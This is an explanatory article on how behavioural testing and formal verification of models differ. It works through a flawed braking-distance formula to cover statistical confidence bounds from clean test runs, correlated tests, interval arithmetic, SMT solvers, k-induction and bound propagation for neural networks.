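# Combining behavioural testing with formal verification of a model's mathematics

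## What is the difference between testing a model and verifying its mathematics?

In engineering and machine learning, a model is a mathematical function or program whose outputs inform or determine a decision. Examples include the formula a railway uses to calculate a train's stopping distance and a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. When the decision affects safety, someone has to justify relying on the model, and testing it and verifying its mathematics are two different ways this can be done.

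A behavioural test runs the model on a chosen case and judges it only by its output. Formal verification examines the model's equations, code or weights and tries to establish, by proof or complete search, a statement about every case in a declared set. Galois' *Formal Methods*, an introduction from a company that does formal verification, compares this to Pythagoras' theorem, which was established by proof rather than by measuring triangles. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for artificial organs, dates the first work on proving things about programs to the 1960s. It also cites the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998 with proof in place of unit tests.

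### A braking formula with a fault in it

Suppose a driver-assistance system needs to know how much clear road a car requires in order to stop. Its engineers write down the required distance D, in metres, for a speed v in metres per second:

D(v) = 0.7v + v²/14, for speeds from 0 to 20

D(v) = 0.5v + v²/13, for speeds above 20 and up to 40

The first term in each line is the distance the car travels before the brakes act, given a delay of 0.7 or 0.5 seconds. The second is the braking distance, where 14 and 13 are twice the deceleration (7 and 6.5 metres per second squared). Two teams could have fitted the lines to different data, one for town driving and one for motorways, and neither line looks wrong.

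The formula should never give a shorter distance for a higher speed. More precisely, for any two speeds v₁ and v₂ between 0 and 40, if v₁ is less than v₂, then D(v₁) is no greater than D(v₂). This is an example of a property, a precise statement that the model must satisfy for every case in a declared set. Here, each case is a pair of speeds.

To test the formula, we can run it at every whole metre per second from 0 to 40 and check that each answer is at least as large as the one before. All 41 runs pass. Around the point where the two lines meet, D(20) = 42.57 m and D(21) = 44.42 m. That rise is only 1.85 m, compared with 3.49 m for the step before and 3.81 m for the step after. A careful engineer might wonder about that, but the test checks only that the distance doesn't fall. A check at every half metre per second would also pass, because D(20.5) is 42.58 m, about half a centimetre more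 than D(20).

But D(20.1) = 41.13 m, so a car travelling at 20.1 metres per second gets nearly a metre and a half less road than one travelling at 20. The property fails for speeds just above 20, up to about 20.5. The pair 20 and 20.1 is a counterexample, a specific case in which the property fails.

Someone who reads the formula finds this quickly. Within each line both terms grow with v, so D can fall only at the join. At 20 the lower line gives 42.57 m, while the upper line, extended down to the same speed, gives 40.77 m. That one comparison settles the question for every pair of speeds in the range, including pairs that nobody would think to try. It also makes the distinction between the two methods a little less sharp. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a test can complete a proof. Once a whole class of cases has been shown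 to pass or fail together, running one of them settles the rest.

### Sound and complete

The general problem has a compact form. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) sets it out for a network f, a set X of admissible inputs and a property ψ of the outputs. The question is whether

∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x)),

that is, whether ψ holds for every x in X. In practice *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) has verifiers hunt for the opposite, some x in X for which ψ fails. If the search turns one up, that is the counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the property is proved.

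The braking property does not quite fit this pattern, because it compares two outputs of the same model. The standard file format for neural-network properties could not express a property that applies one network twice until its second version came out in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report this change in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on that year's verification contest.

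A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) allows a verifier to answer "true", "false" or "unknown". The "unknown" answer makes it possible for a verifier to be sound without being complete.

A test suite is also a checker if a pass counts as "true", but it is unsound, meaning it can accept a wrong program. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a toy example. The task is to write a program that recognises prime numbers, and the only test is the number 3. A program that answers "yes" to 3 and "no" to everything else passes. The whole-number speed tests are unsound in the same way, since they accept a formula that breaks the property. If its expected answers are right, a test suite never rejects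 a correct program, so it is complete but unsound. Szász and colleagues make the same observation about any search that answers "true" whenever it finds no counterexample.

Provers tend to have the opposite weakness, in that they can fail to confirm a property that is true. For speeds from 0 to 20, the distance D required by the braking formula is never less than 0.7v, the distance the car covers before braking starts, because the rest of the formula, v²/14, is never negative. A crude checker that works out the range of each quantity separately gets 0 to 42.57 m for D and 0 to 14 m for 0.7v, so it can only place the difference between −14 and 42.57 m. Because that range includes negative values, the checker has to return "unknown". *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, describes the same "don't know" outcome for verifiers that work with bounds.

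Better checkers produce fewer of these, but there is a limit. Wilf and colleagues cite Henry Rice's 1953 theorem, which implies that no general-purpose analysis of programs in an ordinary programming language can be both sound and complete. An analysis can be both for narrower classes of model, but it takes more computing time. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) states that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, which in practice means that the worst cases become unmanageable as the network grows. The same paper reports that tools start to struggle at a few million neurons.

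The contest's scoring gives an idea of how people in the field weigh the two kinds of error. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues require a counterexample from the tool that claims a violation, and the organisers run the network on that input themselves. They can do so because a counterexample, however much work went into finding it, is a behavioural test that the network fails. For example, a calculator is enough to confirm the counterexample at 20.1.

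### What "all parameters" can mean

A claim that somebody has checked a model "for all parameters" needs a second look, because the word covers quite different things.

It may mean the inputs and operating conditions. In the braking formula, the only input is the speed. A fuller model would add the gradient, the load and the state of the road. The property above ranges over inputs in this sense.

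It may mean the coefficients that engineers set by hand: 0.7, 14, 0.5 and 13, along with the switching speed of 20. These raise a separate question about which values of the coefficients preserve the property. Suppose only the last divisor, 13, changes, and call it c. The upper line must start no lower than the lower line ends, so 10 + 400/c must be at least 42.57, which requires c to be 12.28 or less. An engineer who tunes this number between 12 and 13 can therefore break the property without changing the formula's structure. To rule this out, a proof must treat the coefficients as a range too, rather than fix them at one set of values.

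In machine learning, "parameters" nearly always means the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them. Verification of a neural network usually holds the weights constant. Szász and colleagues write the network as f(x; θ), where θ is a vector of fixed numbers and only the input x varies. The result covers every input in the declared range, but only for that one set of weights. Retraining changes the weights, so the proof no longer applies. Checking every possible set of weights would be of little use, since nearly all of them make a worthless network.

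"Parameter space" is safest as a term for the values that inputs, settings and operating conditions can take within a declared range, excluding the model's weights. That range can be narrow. The property that researchers study most is local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a small distance ε of one sample. A proof of this property covers every case in the range, but those cases may all be slight variations on a single photograph.

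### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. In 1984, Barry Boehm expressed verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", wording that GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats. For a model, verification means checking whether it meets its stated property, while validation means checking whether that is the property anyone needed and whether the model fits the world.

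"Formal verification" involves mathematical proof, but "verification" on its own often includes testing. IEEE's *System Verification And Validation* uses the word to mean checking whether a system meets its specification, and test runs are one way to do that. A supplier can therefore describe a system as "verified" when nobody has proved anything about it.

The braking formula can satisfy a proved property and still give the wrong distances. Suppose the engineers repair the join so that D never falls, and they prove this property. If someone then divides every distance by ten, the property and its proof still hold, but the formula now gives a car travelling at 20 metres per second about four metres in which to stop. The property doesn't require the distances to be long enough, so someone has to check them by measuring how far a real car travels before it stops.

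A formal specification can also fail to capture what people want. Galois gives the example of a reactor monitor that should shut the system down when temperature readings leave a safe range. The formal contract requires the code to return "true" for readings below 2200 and "false" from 2200 up, and a tool can prove that it does so for every whole number. But neither the code nor the contract has a lower limit, so a reading of −500 counts as valid, even though it would suggest a broken sensor. The contract needs to be reviewed even though the code meets it. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes a similar mistake in a property written for a short list-searching function. The property was wrong for one kind of list, and the author noticed this only when checking the finished essay.

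Malhotra and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that specialises in formal verification, acknowledge that a proof moves the gaps rather than removing them. They say the gaps end up in properties nobody thought to state, in assumptions about hardware and surroundings, and in the match between the mathematical model and the software that runs. They still favour proof because these gaps are at least identified, so people can debate or monitor them.

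NASA has long separated verification from validation. Its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which aims to reduce the risk in decisions based on models, sets requirements for each and grades a model on each. The accompanying handbook (NASA, 2026) extends the guidance to AI models.

### From a single test to a proof

Several methods fall between a single test run and a full proof, and each supports a different conclusion. The braking formula illustrates the differences.

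| Method | Applied to the braking formula | What a result without failures would support |
|---|---|---|
| Single test | D(20) is 42.57 m, as expected | The model is right in that case |
| Fixed grid | Speeds 0, 1, 2 and so on to 40: no failure | The property holds among those 41 speeds |
| Random sampling | Each random pair of speeds has about 1 chance in 6,300 of exposing the fault | Failures are probably rare, if the samples resemble real use |
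| Complete enumeration | A sensor that reports in steps of 0.1 can give 401 speeds: failure at 20.1 | The property holds for every speed the sensor can report |
| Proof | Both lines rise, so compare them at 20: failure | The property holds for every speed in the range |

A thousand pairs drawn uniformly at random from the whole range would miss the fault about 85% of the time. A clean run of samples can still support a statistical conclusion. In *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations*, Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues (2019) describe statistical model checking, which uses sampled runs to estimate the probability that a property holds, given assumptions about how the inputs are distributed.

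The same paper describes a cleverer way to choose tests, in which a search program scores each test by how close it came to a violation and then tries more cases near the closest ones. On the braking formula, the oddly small rise between 20 and 21 would count as a near miss, so the search would try values in between and soon reach 20.1. If the search found no violation, though, the conclusion would be no stronger than for any other set of tests. Nejati and colleagues contrast this with model checking, which tries to check a model exhaustively against a formal property and so can show that faults are absent as well as present.

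Testing amounts to proof if the set of cases is finite and every case is run, but there can be too many cases to run. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Running all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that there is no convincing way to show such a device correct while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope is to use its internal structure. This argument is behind his often-quoted remark that testing can reveal bugs but never their absence.

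Computers are faster now, and at a billion multiplications a second, testing Dijkstra's circuit exhaustively would take about seven months. The braking formula has a single input, and a computer that stores speeds in the common 32-bit format can represent roughly 1.1 billion of them between 0 and 40, so trying every one is practical. A second input with as many values would increase the time to 39 years at a billion runs a second, and a third would increase it to about 43 billion years. Faster computers alone will not make exhaustive testing practical for models with many inputs, such as those that take camera images, which have thousands of values.

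People disagree about how far along this range a safety claim has to go. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) arrange methods for checking AI systems on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc tests are at level 1, randomised tests at level 3, and automated attacks that also look at the system's internal states at level 5. In their view, strong guarantees begin only at level 8, where the checker can work out how much of the space it has yet to cover, and formal proof comes at levels 9 and 10. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* is more favourable to testing. It argues that a little testing may well find a real bug, whereas a little verification often produces only warnings that something might be wrong, which people ignore. The braking formula is a poor example of this, because the proof took a few lines and 81 evenly spaced tests missed the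 fault. A network with millions of neurons is a much better example, because a single run takes a fraction of a second and a proof may never finish.

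## How much can a passed test suite establish?

Unless a test suite runs every case, it cannot prove a property, but a clean run still limits how often the model can be failing. Suppose each test draws a case at random from those the system will meet in use, and the model fails on such a case with probability p. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure probability at which a clean run would be a 1-in-20 piece of luck, set

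(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the 95% upper confidence bound, and they call the shortcut the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without that complication can claim only that its risk is below about 3%.

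The 95% means that a model with p above 3/n would pass the whole suite at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that p lies below 3/n, which would also depend on what people had reason to believe before testing. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If one of the n tests fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

### From thousands of tests to billions of hours

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a reliability target from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The target allows a reactor protection system to fail on at most one in 10,000 of the occasions when it has to act. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

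Running thousands of tests can be quick. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated set-up that ran 320 test cases a second on each processor core, using a control algorithm already in service. At that speed, one core can run 30,000 tests in about a minute and a half. Checking the answers took most of the time, since the algorithm alone could run around a million cases a second.

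Evaluators of AI systems use the same arithmetic. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a reliability benchmark for AI agents, plans a few hundred runs per condition in order to claim that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful response are enough to claim a harm rate below 1%. AdvBench, a set of 520 adversarial prompts, is large enough to support that claim, but it provides very little evidence about rarer harms. A model with a harm rate of 0.05% is only about 1.3 times as likely to give no harmful responses to the 520 prompts as a model with a rate of 0.1%.

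Life-critical flight software has targets of around one failure in a billion hours. If the failure rate λ is constant, the probability of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and the same reasoning gives t ≈ 3/λ. Testing to this target would therefore take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would reduce that to 340 years.

### Why redundancy and bug records do not close the gap

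Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways to avoid the long testing times needed to establish very low failure probabilities, and found none. They calculated how long it would take to establish a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. For a system that acts once a day, testing would take 1.3 years if each case took a tenth of a second. But flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second and usually needs most of the computer's capacity to keep up, so it can't be tested much faster than it runs. At ten inputs a second, tested at the speed of real operation, it would take 1.14 million years.

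Researchers can try to establish more from testing by using a reliability-growth model, which extrapolates from the bugs that programmers have found and repaired. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program from an earlier experiment, whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. However, the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

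The estimated reliability of a redundant system depends heavily on whether its versions fail independently. If separate teams write three versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote, it fails only when at least two versions are wrong together. When each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, this happens about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the system's probability of failure is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli can say only that this probability lies between zero and about 1%.

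Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In the best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs, and far more failures coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Showing that better versions would behave differently requires measuring how often they fail together, which is the original testing problem again. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it. Redundancy may still help, but nobody can put a trustworthy number on its benefit at such low failure rates. Butler and Finelli apply the same restriction to formal verification, since no experiment could establish whether it produces better ultra-reliable software than redundancy does.

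Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what can be predicted from a record without failures. If an assessor initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible, then after t hours without failure, the probability of another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of getting through a second year, and its probability of failing in the next ten hours is about one in 900. An assessor who starts with good reasons to trust the system can reach a lower probability of failure, but reaching one in a billion after any feasible amount of testing requires initial trust that is already almost that strong, so the tests contribute little to the conclusion.

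### What the bound assumes

The 3/n bound applies to the distribution of cases the tests were drawn from, so it holds in real use only if that distribution resembles the system's operational profile, which is the distribution of cases it meets in use. The fault in the braking formula appears only when one speed lies between about 19.5 and 20 metres per second and the other is slightly above 20. If testers draw pairs of speeds uniformly from the whole range of 0 to 40, about 0.016% of them expose the fault, and it takes roughly 19,000 pairs to have a 95% chance of exposing it. If they draw both speeds from between 19 and 21, about 6% do, and 46 pairs are enough. A fleet of cars that cruises at 20 metres per second would therefore trigger the fault far more often than the uniform tests do.

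Testing also needs an oracle, which judges whether each output is correct. It may be a person, a second program or a written specification. If it detects only half of the failures, n clean tests support a bound of 6/n rather than 3/n. Judging outputs can be hard. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Finding out which requires reconstructing what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation that has its own errors. They also find that records which count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to over-optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use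 them cautiously.

The system also has to stay the same. Ashmore notes that the test hardware must faithfully reproduce the hardware in service. A repair changes the software too, so on a strict reading the count of passed tests restarts from zero. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a nuclear case in which engineers who see a failure take the protection system offline, fix it and resume with a fresh sequence of demands.

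### Tests that pass or fail together

Independence is the assumption that recent work has damaged most. Failures often come in clusters. An aircraft flies into turbulence and stays there for several minutes, or one error corrupts a program's memory and causes the next. In their paper on the unnecessity of assuming independence, Salako and Zhao use a simple model of this in which λ now stands for the probability that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. The probability of n clean tests becomes

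(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ equals p, a failure makes the next one no more likely, and the expression reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. When λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. There are then a tenth as many separate runs for the tests to hit, so the reactor system would need about 300,000 clean tests instead of 30,000. When λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, and the expression is 1 − p however large n is. A system slightly worse than one failure in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing every test.

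Few people would believe in that last case, but it matters to anyone who cannot rule it out. Salako and Zhao calculated the lowest confidence that could be justified for an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that failures cluster. As clean tests accumulate, that confidence at first rises much as it would if the tests were independent, then levels off and falls, eventually towards zero. If a system has any faults at all, independent tests are very unlikely to produce a long enough clean run, so such a run makes it more likely that the tests are all alike. They may all be easy, or the oracle may be missing the failures.

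This calculation assumes the worst case, and an assessor with grounds to exclude extreme clustering would avoid the collapse in confidence. Salako and Zhao's second paper gives another way to avoid it, which requires some prior probability θ that the software has no faults. A perfect record could then be due to faultless software as well as to clustering, and confidence settles at about θ/(θ + φ), where φ is the prior probability of clustering. With θ at 70% and φ at 5%, it settles at 93%. More clean tests can't raise it, and the initial 70% has to come from evidence other than the tests.

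Correlation also weakens a suite of different tests applied to one model. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates how many tests a machine-learning model must pass before release for 99% of released models to be acceptable. The calculation assumes that about one candidate in a hundred is good, that each test misses a bad candidate 30% of the time, and that each test fails a good one 5% of the time. Eight independent tests are enough. If a flaw that escapes one test tends to escape the others, the number rises to 74 at a correlation of 0.3 and to 5,182 at 0.5. At 0.5, the suite also rejects more than nine in ten good models. These numbers are calculated from assumed error rates rather than measured on real test suites, and few teams would know which of the three applied to them.

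### Choosing tests that find faults

Most testers pick cases they think are likely to fail rather than sampling from an operational profile. There are several ways to pick such cases.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. Statement coverage counts the lines run, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. Two tests of the braking formula, at 10 and 30 metres per second, run both of its lines and cover both outcomes of its only decision, which is whether the speed is above 20. They score 100% on both measures and give plausible answers of 14.1 m and 84.2 m, but they miss the fault. Modified condition/decision coverage, a stricter measure for critical aircraft software, also requires tests to show that each part of a compound decision can change the outcome by itself. The same two tests satisfy this requirement because the decision has only one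 part.

Boundary-value testing tries inputs around the points where a model's behaviour changes. A tester who tried 20 and then 20.1 could find the fault in two runs by comparing the answers and seeing the required distance drop. Checking each answer against the written formula would show nothing wrong, because the program calculates exactly what the formula specifies.

Property-based testing builds in that comparison. The tester writes down the property, and a tool generates random cases and checks each one against it. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), an AI system wrote such tests for existing software, and the researchers reported 180 bugs, of which developers have so far confirmed 65 as new. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs, so testing only for those would have missed the other 156.

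The number of test cases needed to find a fault can depend heavily on how the tool generates them. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing property-based testing tools, warns against drawing the inputs to a property independently when the fault depends on a relation between them. The braking fault depends on such a relation, because it appears only when two speeds are close together. If the tool draws the first speed from the whole range and places the second at most one metre per second above it, about 940 pairs give a 95% chance of finding the fault, compared with 19,000 for independent draws.

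The guided search that Nejati and colleagues describe, which moves towards near misses, would find the fault if it had a suitable score. The rise in distance between 20 and 21 is small only compared with the steps on either side. The rise between 0 and 1 is smaller, at 0.77 m, so a search for the smallest rise would start at the wrong end of the range. Comparing each step with its neighbours would work better.

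A clean result from any of these methods gives no 3/n bound, unless the test cases happen to follow the operational profile. The methods are meant to find faults for repair, and it isn't obvious that they leave the software more reliable than random sampling from that profile would. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares the two approaches mathematically, by how often a program would still fail after the repairs, and finds that either can produce the more reliable program. Fault-seeking tests do well when the testers guess correctly where the bugs are, but they can turn up many failures that would almost never occur in use. Sampling from the profile tends to find the most frequent failures first.

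Testers can sometimes try every input in the most important cases instead of sampling. Ashmore gives the example of a monitor that must shut a system down under certain conditions. If only a few million inputs meet those conditions, a computer can try them all and determine whether the monitor ever fails to shut the system down. Ruling out unnecessary shutdowns would need a separate argument.

Testing also covers things that no analysis of the formula can. When engineers drive a car fitted with the braking software, they also test the speed sensor, the compiled program, the processor, the wiring and the brakes, along with any interactions between them that nobody thought to model. If the sensor reported kilometres per hour while the formula expected metres per second, every proof about the formula would still be correct, but the engineers would notice on the first drive that something was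 badly wrong.

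## How can every setting of a model be checked at once?

A test suite runs a model one case at a time. To draw a conclusion about every case in a range, a tool must either run them all or calculate with whole sets of cases. The braking formula is small enough to show how the main methods do this and where each starts to work poorly.

### Running every case

Complete enumeration requires a finite list of inputs, which rounding can provide. If a speed sensor reports in steps of 0.1, the braking formula has 401 possible speeds, which form 80,200 pairs. Checking that D never falls as speed increases takes only 400 comparisons, because if D never falls from one speed to the next, it can't fall between any two speeds on the list.

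Rounding also keeps the number of cases manageable as inputs are added, but only up to a point. With 201 gradients, 50 loads and 100 values for the road's grip, a fuller formula has about 400 million combinations. A computer that runs a million a second can get through them in under seven minutes. Adding two more inputs with 100 values each raises the time to 47 days.

Enumeration is sound and complete for the listed inputs, but it doesn't cover the inputs between them. A limit on the model's slope can cover those. Above 20 metres per second, the distance D grows by at most 6.65 m for each extra metre per second. Every speed in that range is less than 0.1 from the next speed on the list, so its distance is within 0.67 m of a calculated one. The longest distance on the list is 143.1 m, so no speed above 20 can require more than about 143.8 m. Running the model on the listed speeds could not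 establish this bound alone, because the slope limit comes from the formula.

### Calculating with ranges

Interval arithmetic puts a range in place of each number and works out the range of each result. The rules for addition and subtraction are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

For multiplication, the tool multiplies each end of one range by each end of the other and keeps the smallest and largest of the four products.

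On the upper line of the braking formula, for speeds from 20 to 40, 0.5v lies between 10 and 20 and v²/13 lies between 30.8 and 123.1. Adding these bounds puts D between 40.8 and 143.1 m. This one calculation covers every speed in the range and takes little longer than an ordinary run. The result is sound as long as the tool allows for its own rounding errors.

The range can be much too wide, though. The crude checker that could not confirm that D is at least 0.7v was using interval arithmetic, which treats the v in D and the v in 0.7v as unrelated. Its lower limit of −14 m comes from pairing a speed of 0 in D with a speed of 20 in 0.7v, but no car travels at both speeds at once. Similarly, v − v gets a range of −20 to 20. Mathematicians call this the dependency problem.

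Rewriting the formula can help. Cancelling 0.7v leaves v²/14, and interval arithmetic then gives 0 to 28.6 m, which proves the property. Most models don't simplify this easily. Narrower ranges also help, but there are more of them to check. A range one metre per second wide allows a mismatch of at most 0.7 m instead of 14 m.

### Searching for a counterexample with a solver

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that looks for values that make a set of logical and arithmetic conditions true together, or proves that no such values exist. To verify a property, engineers give the solver a description of a violation. For the braking formula, the query is

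0 ≤ v₁ < v₂ ≤ 40 and D(v₁) > D(v₂).

The solver handles the logic and the arithmetic separately. Each speed can fall on the lower or the upper line of the formula, which gives four combinations. If both speeds are on the lower line, the second condition becomes

(v₁ − v₂)(0.7 + (v₁ + v₂)/14) > 0.

The first factor is negative and the second is positive, so this is impossible. The same argument, with 0.5 and 13, rules out both speeds being on the upper line. If v₁ is above 20 and v₂ is not, the query contradicts itself, so no arithmetic is needed. That leaves v₁ on the lower line and v₂ on the upper, where the solver finds a solution such as 20 and 20.1. In practice, a solver tries one combination, and if the arithmetic fails, it records the reason and skips every other combination that would fail in the same way.

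Suppose the engineers change the last divisor from 13 to 12. The upper line then starts at 43.3 m, above the 42.6 m where the lower line ends, and the query has no solution. They can also make the divisor a third unknown between 12 and 12.2. The query still has no solution, so one solver run covers every pair of speeds and every divisor in that range.

The same kind of query works for a neural network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version of the standard file format, in which an engineer declares a network and a second one equal to it, and states conditions that link the inputs and outputs of both. Engineers previously had to merge the two copies into a single file, so the solver could not share bounds between them and checked a different file from the one in use. The 2026 verification contest included 50 monotonicity queries about aircraft collision-avoidance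 networks, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools found a counterexample to every one.

An SMT solver gives exact answers, but it can take a very long time. One method always finishes with the right answer for conditions built from addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers, but its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns. When a formula contains sines or exponentials, solvers often return "unknown".

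### Systems that run over time

The braking formula gives one answer for each speed. The controller around it runs in cycles, perhaps 100 a second, and carries some values, called its state, from each cycle to the next. The property to check for such a system is usually that it never reaches a bad state, however long it runs.

Bounded model checking looks for a bad state within a fixed number of cycles, k. The tool writes out k copies of the program's step, one after another, and gives a solver the query

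Start(s₀) and Step(s₀, s₁) and … and Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and (Bad(s₀) or … or Bad(sₖ)).

One query covers every possible sequence of sensor readings because it leaves the readings unknown in every cycle. A solution is a complete history that leads to a failure, which engineers can replay as a test. If there is no solution, the system is safe for the k cycles checked. At 100 cycles a second, k = 100 covers one second of driving. A 16-bit cycle counter overflows after 65,536 cycles, about 11 minutes into a journey, so the check would miss any fault this causes. Raising k makes the query longer, because each cycle adds another copy of the program.

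A method called k-induction can remove the time limit. The tool has to prove two things:

- No bad state occurs in the first k cycles.
- No run of k good states leads to a bad one.

Together, these rule out a first bad state at any time. Bounded model checking proves the first. The second is harder to prove because the k good states can include ones the system never reaches.

Suppose the controller counts its cycles as 0, 1, 2, 3, then runs a self-test and returns to 0. Another routine switches off the brakes if the counter shows 5, so the engineers need to prove that it never does. With k = 1, the proof fails because 4 counts as good and the program would go from 4 to 5. The counter never shows 4, but a query about a single state can't rule it out. With k = 2, the solver must also find a good value that leads to 4. There is none, because the only candidate is 3, which leads to 0. Two good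 values in a row therefore can't lead to 5, and the proof holds for as long as the controller runs.

For some systems no practical k is large enough, and the engineers have to supply a stronger property that implies the one they want. In this example, they could state that the counter never exceeds 3, which a tool can prove with k = 1. Finding such a property is often the hard part. Still, k-induction works on ordinary code. SV-COMP (2026), a yearly contest for software verifiers, ranked the k-induction tool ESBMC-kind second in its category for checking whether C programs can reach an error.

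### Splitting a range until every piece is decided

Branch and bound makes up for loose bounds by splitting the range. The tool first calculates bounds for the whole range and stops if they prove the property. If they don't, it can run the model on a few cases from the range to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the range and repeats the process on each piece.

As an example, take the property that D is never more than 0.1 m below 0.7v, for speeds from 0 to 20. On a piece from a to b, interval arithmetic puts D − 0.7v no lower than

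a²/14 − 0.7(b − a).

For the whole range this is −14 m, far too low, so the tool splits the range at 10. For speeds from 10 to 20 the limit is 0.14 m, so that half is finished. For 0 to 10 it is −7 m, so the tool splits that half again. It finishes after 43 calculations, with 22 pieces. The widest covers ten metres per second, and the narrowest, close to zero, cover less than 0.1. The same check would need 140 pieces if they were all the same width.

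The margin of 0.1 m allows the check to finish. Without it the property is still true, but D and 0.7v are equal at a speed of 0. The piece from 0 to b then has a lower limit of −0.7b, which is negative however small b becomes, so the tool would keep splitting forever. Practical tools stop at a time limit and return "unknown".

Splitting also takes much more computation as inputs are added. Halving each input's range once gives four pieces for two inputs and 1,024 for ten. Tools therefore split the input range mainly for models with few inputs, and must split something else for larger neural networks.

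### Bounds for a neural network

Each layer of a typical neural network is made of neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Bound propagation starts with a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that the outputs cannot leave.

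Consider a network with two neurons,

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x from −1 to 1.

When x is at most 0, y equals x + 1, and when x is above 0, y equals 1, so the true range of y is 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic puts the first term between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so it puts the difference between −1 and 2, which is three times as wide as the true range. This is the dependency problem again, because both neurons use the same x.

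The error builds up in deeper networks because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. For example, the method in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* uses intervals in place of tighter bounds for some neurons, to split the work over two graphics processors. This moved the output bounds by about 4 to 6 in a test network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by more than 700 with six layers.

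Linear bounds avoid much of this by keeping track of x. Suppose the input of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it. The graph of the ReLU then lies below the straight line that joins its two ends,

ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

and above any line αx with a slope α between 0 and 1. In the example l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line for ReLU(x) is (x + 1)/2. For the lower line, take α = 1, which gives x. The other neuron needs no approximation, because x + 1 is never negative and ReLU(x + 1) is simply x + 1. Putting these together,

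y ≤ (x + 1) − x = 1

y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0.

The result is 0 to 1, the true range.

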